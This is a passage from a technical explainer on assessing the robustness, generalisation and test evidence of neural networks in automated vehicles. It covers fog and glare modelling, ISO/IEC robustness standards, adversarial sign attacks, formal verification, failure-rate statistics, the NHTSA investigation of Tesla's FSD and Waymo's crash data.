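For confidence scores, an assessor should ask for calibration results for each class, distance range and lighting condition, along with the lowest confidence score counted. Burton's table on the pedestrian detector also lists two rates for the outputs left after the car discards uncertain ones. The remaining error rate shows how many confident mistakes reach the rest of the car, and the remaining accuracy rate shows how much useful information is kept. In the example with 1,000 boxes, a threshold of 0.9 would leave 60 wrong boxes and 340 correct ones, or 6% and 34% of the original total.

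If the manufacturer relies on conformal prediction, the assessor needs to know what the guarantee covers (one side of a box, a whole box or a whole encounter), how many separate drives the calibration data contain, and which conditions are missing from them. The assessor can test directly whether coverage holds by using new drives, recorded later and in other places. Ries and colleagues tested a detector on CODA, a dataset it was not trained on, and coverage stayed at about 70%. However, they had also calibrated the margins on CODA, so the result provides little evidence of how well coverage would hold for a car that meets new conditions without new calibration data.

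For each monitor, the evidence should include diagnostic coverage by type of error, false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, and the time from the first wrong output to the car's response. Engineers should measure coverage on naturally occurring errors as well as on ones they created, because a monitor may detect artificial noise more easily than an unusual pedestrian. They should also test the monitor and the network together in the triggering conditions they have identified, since low sun could cause both to fail if they use the same camera image.

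All these results apply to one trained version of the network. After retraining, engineers have to recalculate the temperatures and conformal margins and repeat the monitor tests, even if the new version has the same recall.

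## Robustness to degraded and altered inputs

A monitor can catch some of the errors a network makes in fog or glare. Engineers also need to know how much fog or glare causes those errors, which is a question of robustness.

### Local robustness

Engineers can define robustness exactly for a single input. They start with an input i that the system handles correctly, such as an image of a stop sign, and require the system to handle every similar input correctly too. In the notation of the safety contract, the system M is locally robust at i if

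G(i′, M(i′)) is true for every i′ with d(i, i′) ≤ ε

- i′ is an altered version of i.
- d(i, i′) is the distance between the two, for example the largest change in any pixel value.
- ε is the largest distance that still counts as similar.
- G(i′, M(i′)) is true if the output for the altered input meets the guarantees.

A colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. If ε is 2, each value can go up or down by at most 2, so it has five possible levels. An image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 values, so it has 5³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with almost 21,000 digits. Most people could not tell these versions apart, and there are too many to test them all.

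The distance can refer to something other than pixel values, such as the angle of rotation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, gives the example of a network that correctly classifies an image as a car and should give the same answer for every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. The standard calls this stability, and uses sensitivity for the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change. A network also needs some sensitivity, because only a few strokes of paint separate a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. ε therefore has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same.

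### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of fog and glare

Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its surroundings, and the effect grows with distance. In a common optical model, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, and

share of contrast left = e^(−3 × distance / visibility)

| Visibility | Contrast left at 20 m | Contrast left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% | 47% |
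| 100 m | 55% | 22% |
| 50 m | 30% | 5% |

Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 50 and the fog has a brightness of 200. In fairly thin fog, with a visibility of 200 m, the coat's brightness becomes 89 when the pedestrian is 20 m away. This is a change of 39, so local robustness with ε = 2 gives no assurance even in thin fog.

Raising ε to 39 would not solve the problem, because the definition would then cover images in which every pixel changes independently by up to 39 levels, most of which no weather produces. In some of these images, an object that was 78 levels darker than its background would vanish, so no network could detect it.

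Average pixel distance has a different weakness, which is that a harmless change can produce a larger distance than one that hides a pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian takes up 1,000 of the 2 million pixels in an image, and glare raises the brightness of those pixels by 190 levels. The pedestrian is no longer visible, but the average change over the image is only about 0.1 levels. Brightening the whole image by 5 levels is harmless, yet the average change is about 50 times as large.

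Engineers can instead define robustness over named conditions:

G(T(i, c), M(T(i, c))) is true for every c in C

Here T is a procedure that adds a condition to the image, c is the strength of the condition, and C is the range that the claim covers, such as every visibility of 100 m or more. ISO/IEC similarly describes inputs by attributes with limits. It gives the example of a face detector whose requirements specify faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible.

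A claim of this kind is meaningful to a driver or an assessor, but its reliability depends on how accurately T reproduces real conditions. For example, artificial fog that lightens all pixels equally would leave too much contrast on distant pedestrians and too little on near ones. Engineers therefore have to compare artificial fog with images of real fog.

### Snow on a familiar sign and an unfamiliar design

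Suppose a detector trained to recognise stop signs on thousands of clean images misses two signs. Snow covers the lower half of one. The other is clean, but it comes from a country whose stop sign design was not in the training data.

If a detector misses a snow-covered sign but finds it once the snow is removed, the snow caused the error and the detector lacks robustness. A detector that misses an unobstructed sign because it never learned the design lacks generalisation, and clearer images would not help.

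The distinction is harder to draw if the training data contained no snow, because snow is then also new to the network. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (draft, December 2025), covers statistical methods and treats the ability to generalise to data with a different distribution as a form of robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany and used on Austrian German.

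The draft also describes using minimal pairs to separate the two causes. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the condition under test, such as images of the same sign with and without snow. If the network gets the clear image right and the snowy one wrong, the snow caused the error. Comparing separate collections of clear and snowy images gives weaker evidence, because the snowy ones may also show different roads and signs.

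### How weather and sensor problems affect the input

The same condition can affect a camera and a lidar quite differently, so engineers have to test each sensor as well as the combination.

| Condition | Effect on a camera | Effect on a lidar | What engineers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops blur parts of the lens, and wet roads reflect lights | Drops scatter the laser pulses and weaken the returns | Rainfall per hour |
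| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Droplets send back false returns, and distant objects fade | Visibility in metres |
| Darkness | The image contains less light and more noise | Little, because a lidar supplies its own light | Brightness of the scene |
| Sensor noise | The image looks grainy | Measured distances fluctuate | Noise level |
| Misalignment | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Points appear in the wrong direction | Angle in degrees |

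Misalignment can cause an error even if the network performs perfectly. If a knock turns the camera sideways by 1 degree, the system places a pedestrian 50 m away about 87 cm to one side of their true position. SMIRK, the emergency braking demonstrator, permits a position error of only 50 cm. Misalignment also affects networks that combine a camera and a lidar, because the pedestrian's lidar points land on the background beside them.

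### Measuring the drop in performance

A corruption benchmark is a standard test of robustness to degraded inputs. Its designers take labelled images or lidar scans, add one kind of degradation at a time at several strengths, and score the network at each strength. The objects and their labels stay the same, so each degraded input differs from its original only in the degradation.

The interpretation of such scores depends on the training data. Mahin and colleagues measured large night-time losses in models trained without night-time images, so their results do not predict how much performance a production car would lose at night if its developers had collected images at night.

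Under ISO/IEC's draft, engineers use such measurements to decide whether a system is robust enough. They subtract its performance under unexpected conditions from its performance under expected conditions and compare the drop with a threshold. They must set and justify the threshold before the test, so that a manufacturer cannot measure a drop of 12 points and then set the threshold at 15.

The threshold also needs a unit. In that test, the YOLOv8n detector found 45% of people by day and 25% at night, a drop of 20 percentage points, or 44% of the daytime figure. If the limit on the drop were "25%", the detector would pass if the limit meant percentage points but fail if it meant a share of the daytime figure.

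An assessor should ask for a minimum level of performance in each condition as well as a limit on the drop between conditions, because a detector whose performance drops only slightly can still be unsafe. Suppose detector A finds 95% of pedestrians in clear air and 85% in fog, while detector B finds 80% and 75%. If the limit on the drop is 8 percentage points, B counts as robust and A does not, although A finds more pedestrians in fog.

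Engineers can also test stability directly by altering inputs and counting how often the output changes. The test needs no labels, so they can run it on large amounts of unlabelled driving data. However, a detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without fog passes the test.

### Deliberate alteration

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, which seems surprising because networks usually perform well despite random noise of the same size.

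A simplified calculation shows why the two differ. Suppose a detector multiplies each of the 30,000 values in an image by a weight of +0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds the results to get a raw score. For one stop sign, the score is 4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98.

- Random changes of +2 or −2 to every value mostly cancel out. They typically shift the score by about 0.03, and the confidence stays at 0.98.
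- If someone chooses the sign of every change to lower the score, the changes add up to 30,000 × 2 × 0.0001, or 6. The score falls to −2 and the confidence to 0.12.

No pixel value changes by more than 2 in either case. Real networks often behave approximately like simple sums when the changes to their input are small. Good results with random noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to deliberate alteration.

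ISO/IEC's draft measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker can alter each one by up to a fixed amount. The result depends on how well the testers search for harmful alterations. Finding one shows that the network is vulnerable, but if they find none, a better search might still succeed.

Burton's acceptance criterion weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD. This works for fog, which occurs independently of a detector's weaknesses, but not for deliberate alterations, because an attacker can target those weaknesses and make a rare failure happen repeatedly at one junction.

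### Altered signs and commercial vehicles

An attacker on a public road has to change a physical object, such as a sign, because they cannot edit the camera image. The alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers had shown in many tests that such alterations can make a network miss a real sign or detect one that does not exist, but they had generally tested academic models rather than the systems in production cars.

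*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, describes the first large-scale measurement of physical-world adversarial attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some existing attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but this success did not generalise to the other systems and functions. The overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

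The researchers identify spatial memory as a potential major reason. Many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it, so an attack has to defeat the memory as well as the network. The effect of this memory depends on the attacker's goal. As an invented example, suppose the camera takes 20 images of a sign during the approach, the detection results are independent, and one detection is enough to store the sign.

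| Aim of the alteration | Success in a single image | Success against the system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real stop sign | 90% | 0.9²⁰, or 12% |
| Make the system report a false sign | 10% | 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88% |

Memory protects well against hidden signs because the attack has to succeed in every image. However, it makes false signs more dangerous because one success is enough. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring several detections before the system stores a sign, but this makes real signs easier to hide. The calculation overstates the protection if an alteration works equally well in consecutive images, since the 20 results are then not independent.

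The researchers developed new measures of attack success that take memory into account, and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. An attack success rate measured on the network alone is a poor estimate of the risk for the whole car, and may be too high or too low. The low average also obscures the risk for cars whose systems failed every time.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every permitted version of an input without running the network on each one. In the process ISO/IEC describes, engineers express the network as an exact mathematical model, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

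A very small network shows how an inconclusive result can arise. It has one input, x, with a value of 0.4. It computes a = 2x, b = x and y = a − b, and reports a sign if y is above zero. A simple form of abstract interpretation follows the range of each quantity through the network.

| Permitted change in x | Range of a | Range of b | Calculated range of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 | Proof |
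| ±0.20 | 0.40 to 1.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 1.00 | Inconclusive |

The network is in fact robust in both cases, because y always equals x and x stays above zero. The method treats a and b as if they could vary independently, so it includes impossible combinations such as a = 0.40 with b = 0.60. A larger permitted change makes the ranges wider and an inconclusive result more likely.

A solver can avoid this problem by working through the combinations of unit states exactly. In many networks, each unit either passes a value on or outputs zero. If the permitted change could switch 50 of these units either way, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case each extra unit can double the work. Exact proofs are therefore easiest for small networks and small changes, but a camera detector may compute millions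 of unit outputs for each image.

ISO/IEC acknowledges problems with scale but considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network. Skoglund and colleagues, however, write that most machine-learning models are too opaque for formal methods to determine whether they fulfil their safety requirements. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers what the methods have to prove. Formal methods need a mathematical statement, such as "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 2". Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values, so "the network detects pedestrians" is not such a statement.

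A local proof also applies only to the image it started from. If engineers prove local robustness for 9,500 of 10,000 test images, the 95% describes only those images. To apply it to the road, they must assume, as with any other test result, that the images represent the road.

A global property would remove this limitation because it holds for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC explains that such properties are easier to specify when each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A single pixel has no such meaning, so global properties are much harder to define for cameras.

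Statistical methods do not prove that a network is robust, but they can search a much larger range of inputs than methods that do, estimate how often the network breaks a requirement and produce counterexamples. ISO/IEC's draft warns that two further techniques, which estimate the smallest harmful change or measure the complexity of the network's outputs, can compare networks but cannot show on their own that a network is robust enough.

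### Faulty inputs to a battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues studied a battery estimator that uses the previous 300 measurements each of voltage, current and temperature to estimate the state of charge. They tested what happens if one bit in these measurements is stuck at 0 or 1, as it might be after a permanent hardware fault.

The computer stores each measurement as a 64-bit number. The researchers left out the first two bits, because a fault there could crash the program instead of changing the estimate. They set each of the other 62 bits to 0 and to 1 for each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults. For each fault, they ran a complete discharge of the battery and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data.

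Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. This order did not match how much the faults changed the data. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature values changed most but affected the estimate least. The network evidently weights the inputs differently, and as with pixel values, the size of a change is a poor predictor of the harm it does.

Some faults had no effect until the battery had partly discharged. The network receives every measurement as a value between 0 and 1. For values between 0.5 and 1, bit 11 is already 1, so a fault that holds it at 1 changes nothing. Just below 0.5, the bit should be 0, so the same fault makes the stored value four times too large, turning 0.4 into 1.6. For voltage, significant errors from this fault appeared only below a charge of about 44%, so a test that used only a nearly full battery would have missed them.

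The experiment is useful evidence that the network needs protection from faulty inputs, but it does not show whether such inputs would cause the main hazard, overcharging. The battery may overcharge if the network underestimates its charge, and neither of the researchers' error measures distinguishes underestimates from overestimates. The data also covered only discharging, from six training cycles at room temperature, although the researchers expect similar results for charging.

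As a remedy, they propose a simple monitor without AI that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates, but they leave testing it to future work. The tests should include faults in the voltage signal, because a monitor that reads the same faulty signal as the network might fail too.

### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

In the United States, NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system used in production cars, detects when its view of the road is no longer clear enough. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. A separate degradation detection system must detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

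On 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its 2026 document of the same title covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

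In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The network and its monitor therefore appear to have failed together, and such joint failures make diagnostic coverage measured in clear weather misleading.

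A late warning may be no more useful than no warning. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m in a second and needs about 48 m to stop with the hard braking assumed in earlier examples. A driver warned one second before hitting a stationary vehicle at that speed cannot stop in time, even if they react instantly.

Tesla started developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

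NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the evidence that a robustness assessment needs:

- the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from the appearance of an obstruction to its detection, to the driver's warning and to the system switching itself off
- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
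- the true and false positives and negatives of both versions of the degradation detection system
- any trade-offs from changes that Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility.

In its letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. The safety case depends on the driver noticing this warning as well as on the network's robustness. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's public statements, including a post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", match the system's abilities.

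Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, neither a reply nor a recall had become public, and NHTSA had not announced an end to the investigation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* calls an engineering analysis the step that typically precedes a recall, but NHTSA has so far only alleged a defect, not established one.

The nine crashes are not enough to determine how often FSD fails in fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Engineers would also need to know how far cars have driven with FSD in poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather.

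### What an assessor asks for

An assessor needs results over a range of degradation strengths, because "tested in fog" could refer to any visibility from 30 m to 900 m. The range should extend beyond the ODD, because fog can thicken while the car is driving and the assessor has to know whether performance then declines gradually or collapses.

The following invented results show the share of pedestrians within 50 m that a detector finds. The requirement is 93%.

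| Visibility | Daylight | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 97% | 95% |
| 200 m | 96% | 93% |
| 100 m | 94% | 81% |
| 50 m | 78% | 42% |

As visibility falls, the detector begins to fail somewhere between 100 m and 50 m in daylight, and between 200 m and 100 m at night. A manufacturer that tested fog only in daylight and darkness only in clear air would have passed the detector for 100 m visibility and for night driving, without discovering that it misses almost one pedestrian in five when the two conditions are combined. The separate results do not predict this miss rate. If fog at 100 m visibility reduced recall by the same proportion at night as by day, the detector would find 92% of pedestrians, but it finds 81%.

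ISO/IEC's draft therefore requires engineers to test each condition separately where possible and also to test "meaningful combinations". They cannot test every combination because the number grows too quickly. With six conditions at three strengths each, testing the conditions separately takes 18 tests, and testing all pairs takes another 135. Covering every possible combination, including those in which some conditions are absent, would take 4,096. An assessor should ask how the manufacturer chose its combinations and whether they reflect conditions that occur together on the road, such as rain and darkness or low sun and a dirty windscreen.

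The ODD limit should leave a margin before the point of failure. In the results above, night-time recall at 200 m visibility is exactly 93%, so a night-time limit of 200 m would leave no margin. The car also has to measure visibility accurately enough to apply the limit, and it needs time to slow down or hand control to the driver.

Engineers may have to repeat the tests even if nobody retrains the network. Developers often store a network's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs faster on the car's computer, and the rounding can change outputs that were close to a threshold. The ISO/IEC draft therefore recommends checking that the converted network still meets its robustness thresholds. It also requires developers to collect new data regularly during operation and test the network on it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

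## Generalisation from test data to the road

Robustness tests degrade scenes that engineers already have. Cars also meet scenes that nobody has recorded, and how well a network handles those is a question of generalisation. Engineers measure it with the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = error rate on new data − error rate on training data

If a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in its training images and 3% of those in new images, the gap is 2 percentage points. Safety depends on the error rate on new data, so, as in robustness tests, a small difference does not make a detector good. When that error rate is high, the gap helps engineers find the reason. A large gap points to overfitting, while a high error rate on both sets suggests that the network or the camera cannot do the task.

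### Three steps from training data to the road

The size of the gap depends on where the new data come from. The miss rates in this table are invented.

| Data | Miss rate | Main reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1% | |
| Test images from the same cities and months | 3% | The network fitted accidental details of the training images |
| The whole ODD | 5% | The test images lack some people, roads and weather that the ODD includes |
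| Another city, or the same city years later | 12% | Signs, vehicles and road layouts are different |

Engineers can measure the rise from 1% to 3% without bias by testing on a random sample of the same recordings. They cannot draw such a sample from the whole operational design domain (ODD), because nobody has a list of every situation in it. Tests inside the ODD give only indirect evidence about another city, or about the same city after e-scooters have become common. For these cases, engineers need new tests or an argument about coverage.

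### How many failure-free hours a target requires

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually rule out any p that would have produced a failure-free test less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

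The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. With no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The earlier figure of 300 pedestrians for a miss rate below 1% comes from this formula.

For continuous driving, the number of hours replaces n. A target of one failure in 10,000 operating hours requires about 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 test cars could drive in a month at ten hours a day. If the system fails during the test, the same claim requires more hours.

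| Failures during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

A system that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000 hours, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of driving 30,000 hours without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail no more than once in about 585,000 hours. Manufacturers should therefore plan for some failures and fix the length of the test in advance.

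In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of hours. In their example, a lane-keeping component has no failures in 2,000 hours, giving an estimate of 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The 95% limit for the same data is three times as high, at 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour. The estimate is an average over all the rates that could have produced the data, so it suits a calculation of expected injuries. An assessor who wants to know how bad the component could plausibly be needs the limit.

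### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials, and consecutive camera frames are not independent. If each drive contributes m frames, and any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ in their errors, the equivalent number of independent frames is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 60,000 frames from 100 drives and a correlation of 0.5, this gives an effective sample size of about 200. Using 60,000 in the formula instead would give a failure rate 300 times lower than the data support. One remedy is to resample whole drives. Engineers draw 100 drives at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and calculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95% of scores as a measure of uncertainty. This method does not work for a test without failures, because every resample would also have none.

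The test routes also have to resemble the routes customers will drive. Suppose a system drives 30,000 hours without a failure, only 300 of them in heavy rain, but customers will spend 10% of their driving time in heavy rain. The data show only that the failure rate in heavy rain is below 3/300, or one in 100 hours. Failures in heavy rain alone could therefore occur once in every 1,000 hours of customer driving, ten times the target.

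Repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such versions to separate tests and release the first that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If they reuse a fixed set of recordings, they risk gradually fitting the system to those recordings, as described earlier, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.

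Finally, test hours from before a software update may not count as evidence for the new version, just as other test results may not hold after retraining. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* about fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a specific task. Some manufacturers divide the software into modules with fixed interfaces so that they can update and test one module without repeating every test of the others. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) warns that this approach works less well as modules depend more on one another, for example when forecasts influence the car's plan and the plan influences the forecasts.

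### The mileage argument and driverless fleets

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the 3/n formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same speed, 30,000 hours of driving cover only 750,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that such cars were safe before they went on sale. Werling and colleagues call reliance on test driving the "Approval Trap", and avoid it by testing redundant components separately.

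By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company still considers this too little to compare fatal crashes with statistical significance. More frequent events need fewer miles. These are Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
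|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reduction varies between cities largely because the human crash rate varies. San Francisco has the greatest reduction, but Waymo's crash rate is lower in Phoenix and Austin. The human figures include a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%.

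For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because of chance, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%.

Waymo made the comparison, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The result has barely changed since then, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. This is strong evidence that the service has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities.

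A crash rate is much weaker evidence about any one network than about the whole system, because it reflects the combined performance of cameras, lidar, radar, forecasting, planning, maps and remote staff. If the camera network missed more pedestrians after an update but lidar detected them, the crash rate might not change.

The figures also combine many software releases. Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles. It would have been in 3 or 4 injury crashes at the usual rate, and about 7 at twice that rate. But a release no worse than its predecessors would also have 7 or more by chance about 5% of the time, so a doubling of the crash rate could easily go unnoticed for months. Waymo uses a separate safety case, rather than the fleet comparison, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

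The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The results therefore do not show how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

### Covering the operational design domain

Fleet data accumulate only after release, so before then engineers need evidence that the tests cover the whole ODD. The earlier example of an ODD model had 36 combinations of pedestrian, lighting and distance. A single image of each would give full coverage in the sense used there but almost no information about error rates. To show a miss rate below 1% in every combination, engineers need about 300 independent encounters for each, or 10,800 in total.

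Random driving will not supply enough examples of rare situations. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a wheelchair user at night at short range, the cars would need 30 million encounters to collect 300 of that kind. Engineers therefore stage the rare situations. Suppose that a vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 10,000 miles, and a car passes 1,000 staged versions of this encounter without a failure. The probability of failure per encounter is then below 0.3%, so the failure rate from this scenario is below 3 in 10 million miles. Reaching the same result by ordinary driving would take 10 million failure-free miles, the distance needed to meet 1,000 blocked lanes.

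The staged encounters have to resemble real ones. In their blocked-lane example, Werling and colleagues first use data from customer cars to estimate how far vehicles stick out into the lane, at what angle they stand and how fast the approaching car is travelling. They also estimate how these quantities vary together, since choosing each one separately would produce combinations that rarely occur. They draw 1,000 encounters at random from the resulting model and re-enact them on a test track.

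To find out which conditions matter, they vary them deliberately. One experiment covers four factors:

- the sideways offset of the blocking vehicle (0.5 or 1.5 m)
- its angle (0 or 30 degrees)
- the approaching car's speed (8 or 17 m/s)
- rain (0 or 3 mm per hour).

The team first tests all the factors at their low values and then raises one at a time, with 20 runs for each of the five settings. This takes 100 runs, compared with 320 for all 16 combinations, but it cannot reveal a problem that appears only when rain and a large angle coincide. The framework relies on the observation that a few factors usually explain most of a system's behaviour. That is plausible for a radar's range but less certain for a neural network, which may react to a detail that no expert would list. Even in the paper's example of a fitted model, the factors explained only about 48% of the variation in the logarithm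 of a sensor's detection distance. The framework treats the rest as random variation in its simulations.

Staged tests cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of, but engineers can estimate how likely new types of situation are. Suppose test cars record 2,000 unusual events, such as a mattress on the road, and engineers sort them into types. If 50 types occurred exactly once, the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 50/2,000, or 2.5%. This calculation, called the Good–Turing estimate, assumes that future events come from the same roads and conditions, and it does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

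Independent testers can also search for unknown failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The testers also found several dangerous scenarios previously unknown for this system. A few thousand miles of any realistic driving would reveal a failure rate this high. Scenario tests save far more effort with a good system, which may drive millions of miles between failures.

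Tests have to cover how the car responds to a hazard as well as whether it detects it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The system could have passed a test that only checked whether it detected floods. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it in effect narrowed the ODD by stopping the vehicles from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

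### Simulation as evidence

Simulators can repeat a dangerous scenario thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, but the results are valid for the road only as far as the simulator reproduces what matters there. Ullrich and colleagues describe the difference between simulation and reality as a risk in itself. They recommend that engineers return to real driving gradually, improving both the simulator and the driving system as they do.

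More simulated runs cannot make up for conditions that the simulator does not model. Suppose a car completes a million random runs without a failure, so its failure rate in the simulator is below 3 in a million. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves glare from a wet road, which the simulator does not model, the car could fail in every such encounter. Its real failure rate could be 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the upper limit from simulation.

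Engineers can check a simulator by re-enacting its scenarios on a test track. If simulator and track agree on whether the car stops in time in 300 randomly chosen scenarios, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often they disagree in scenarios of that kind. This is useful, but far from enough to support a claim of one failure in a million based on simulation alone. Engineers learn more if they also compare intermediate results, such as the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian, because two runs can both end safely for different reasons.

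Until November 2026, no internationally agreed method existed for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the new ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify virtual test environments. The standard covers the simulation environment's performance, development process and use. Manufacturers can use a qualification to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, a recent set of approval rules for automated driving, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements. Even a good qualification result does not show whether the scenarios a manufacturer chose to run in the simulator represent the road.

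### Performance in new places

A network's test score can depend heavily on whether its training data included the test streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving networks, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. The benchmark's developers had kept training and test drives separate, but many of the drives ran along the same streets.

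The researchers redivided the data by area, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each network twice, once on the original division and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, comfort and progress, like the combined open-loop score described earlier.

| Network | Input | Original division | Division by area | Loss |
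|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | Only the car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

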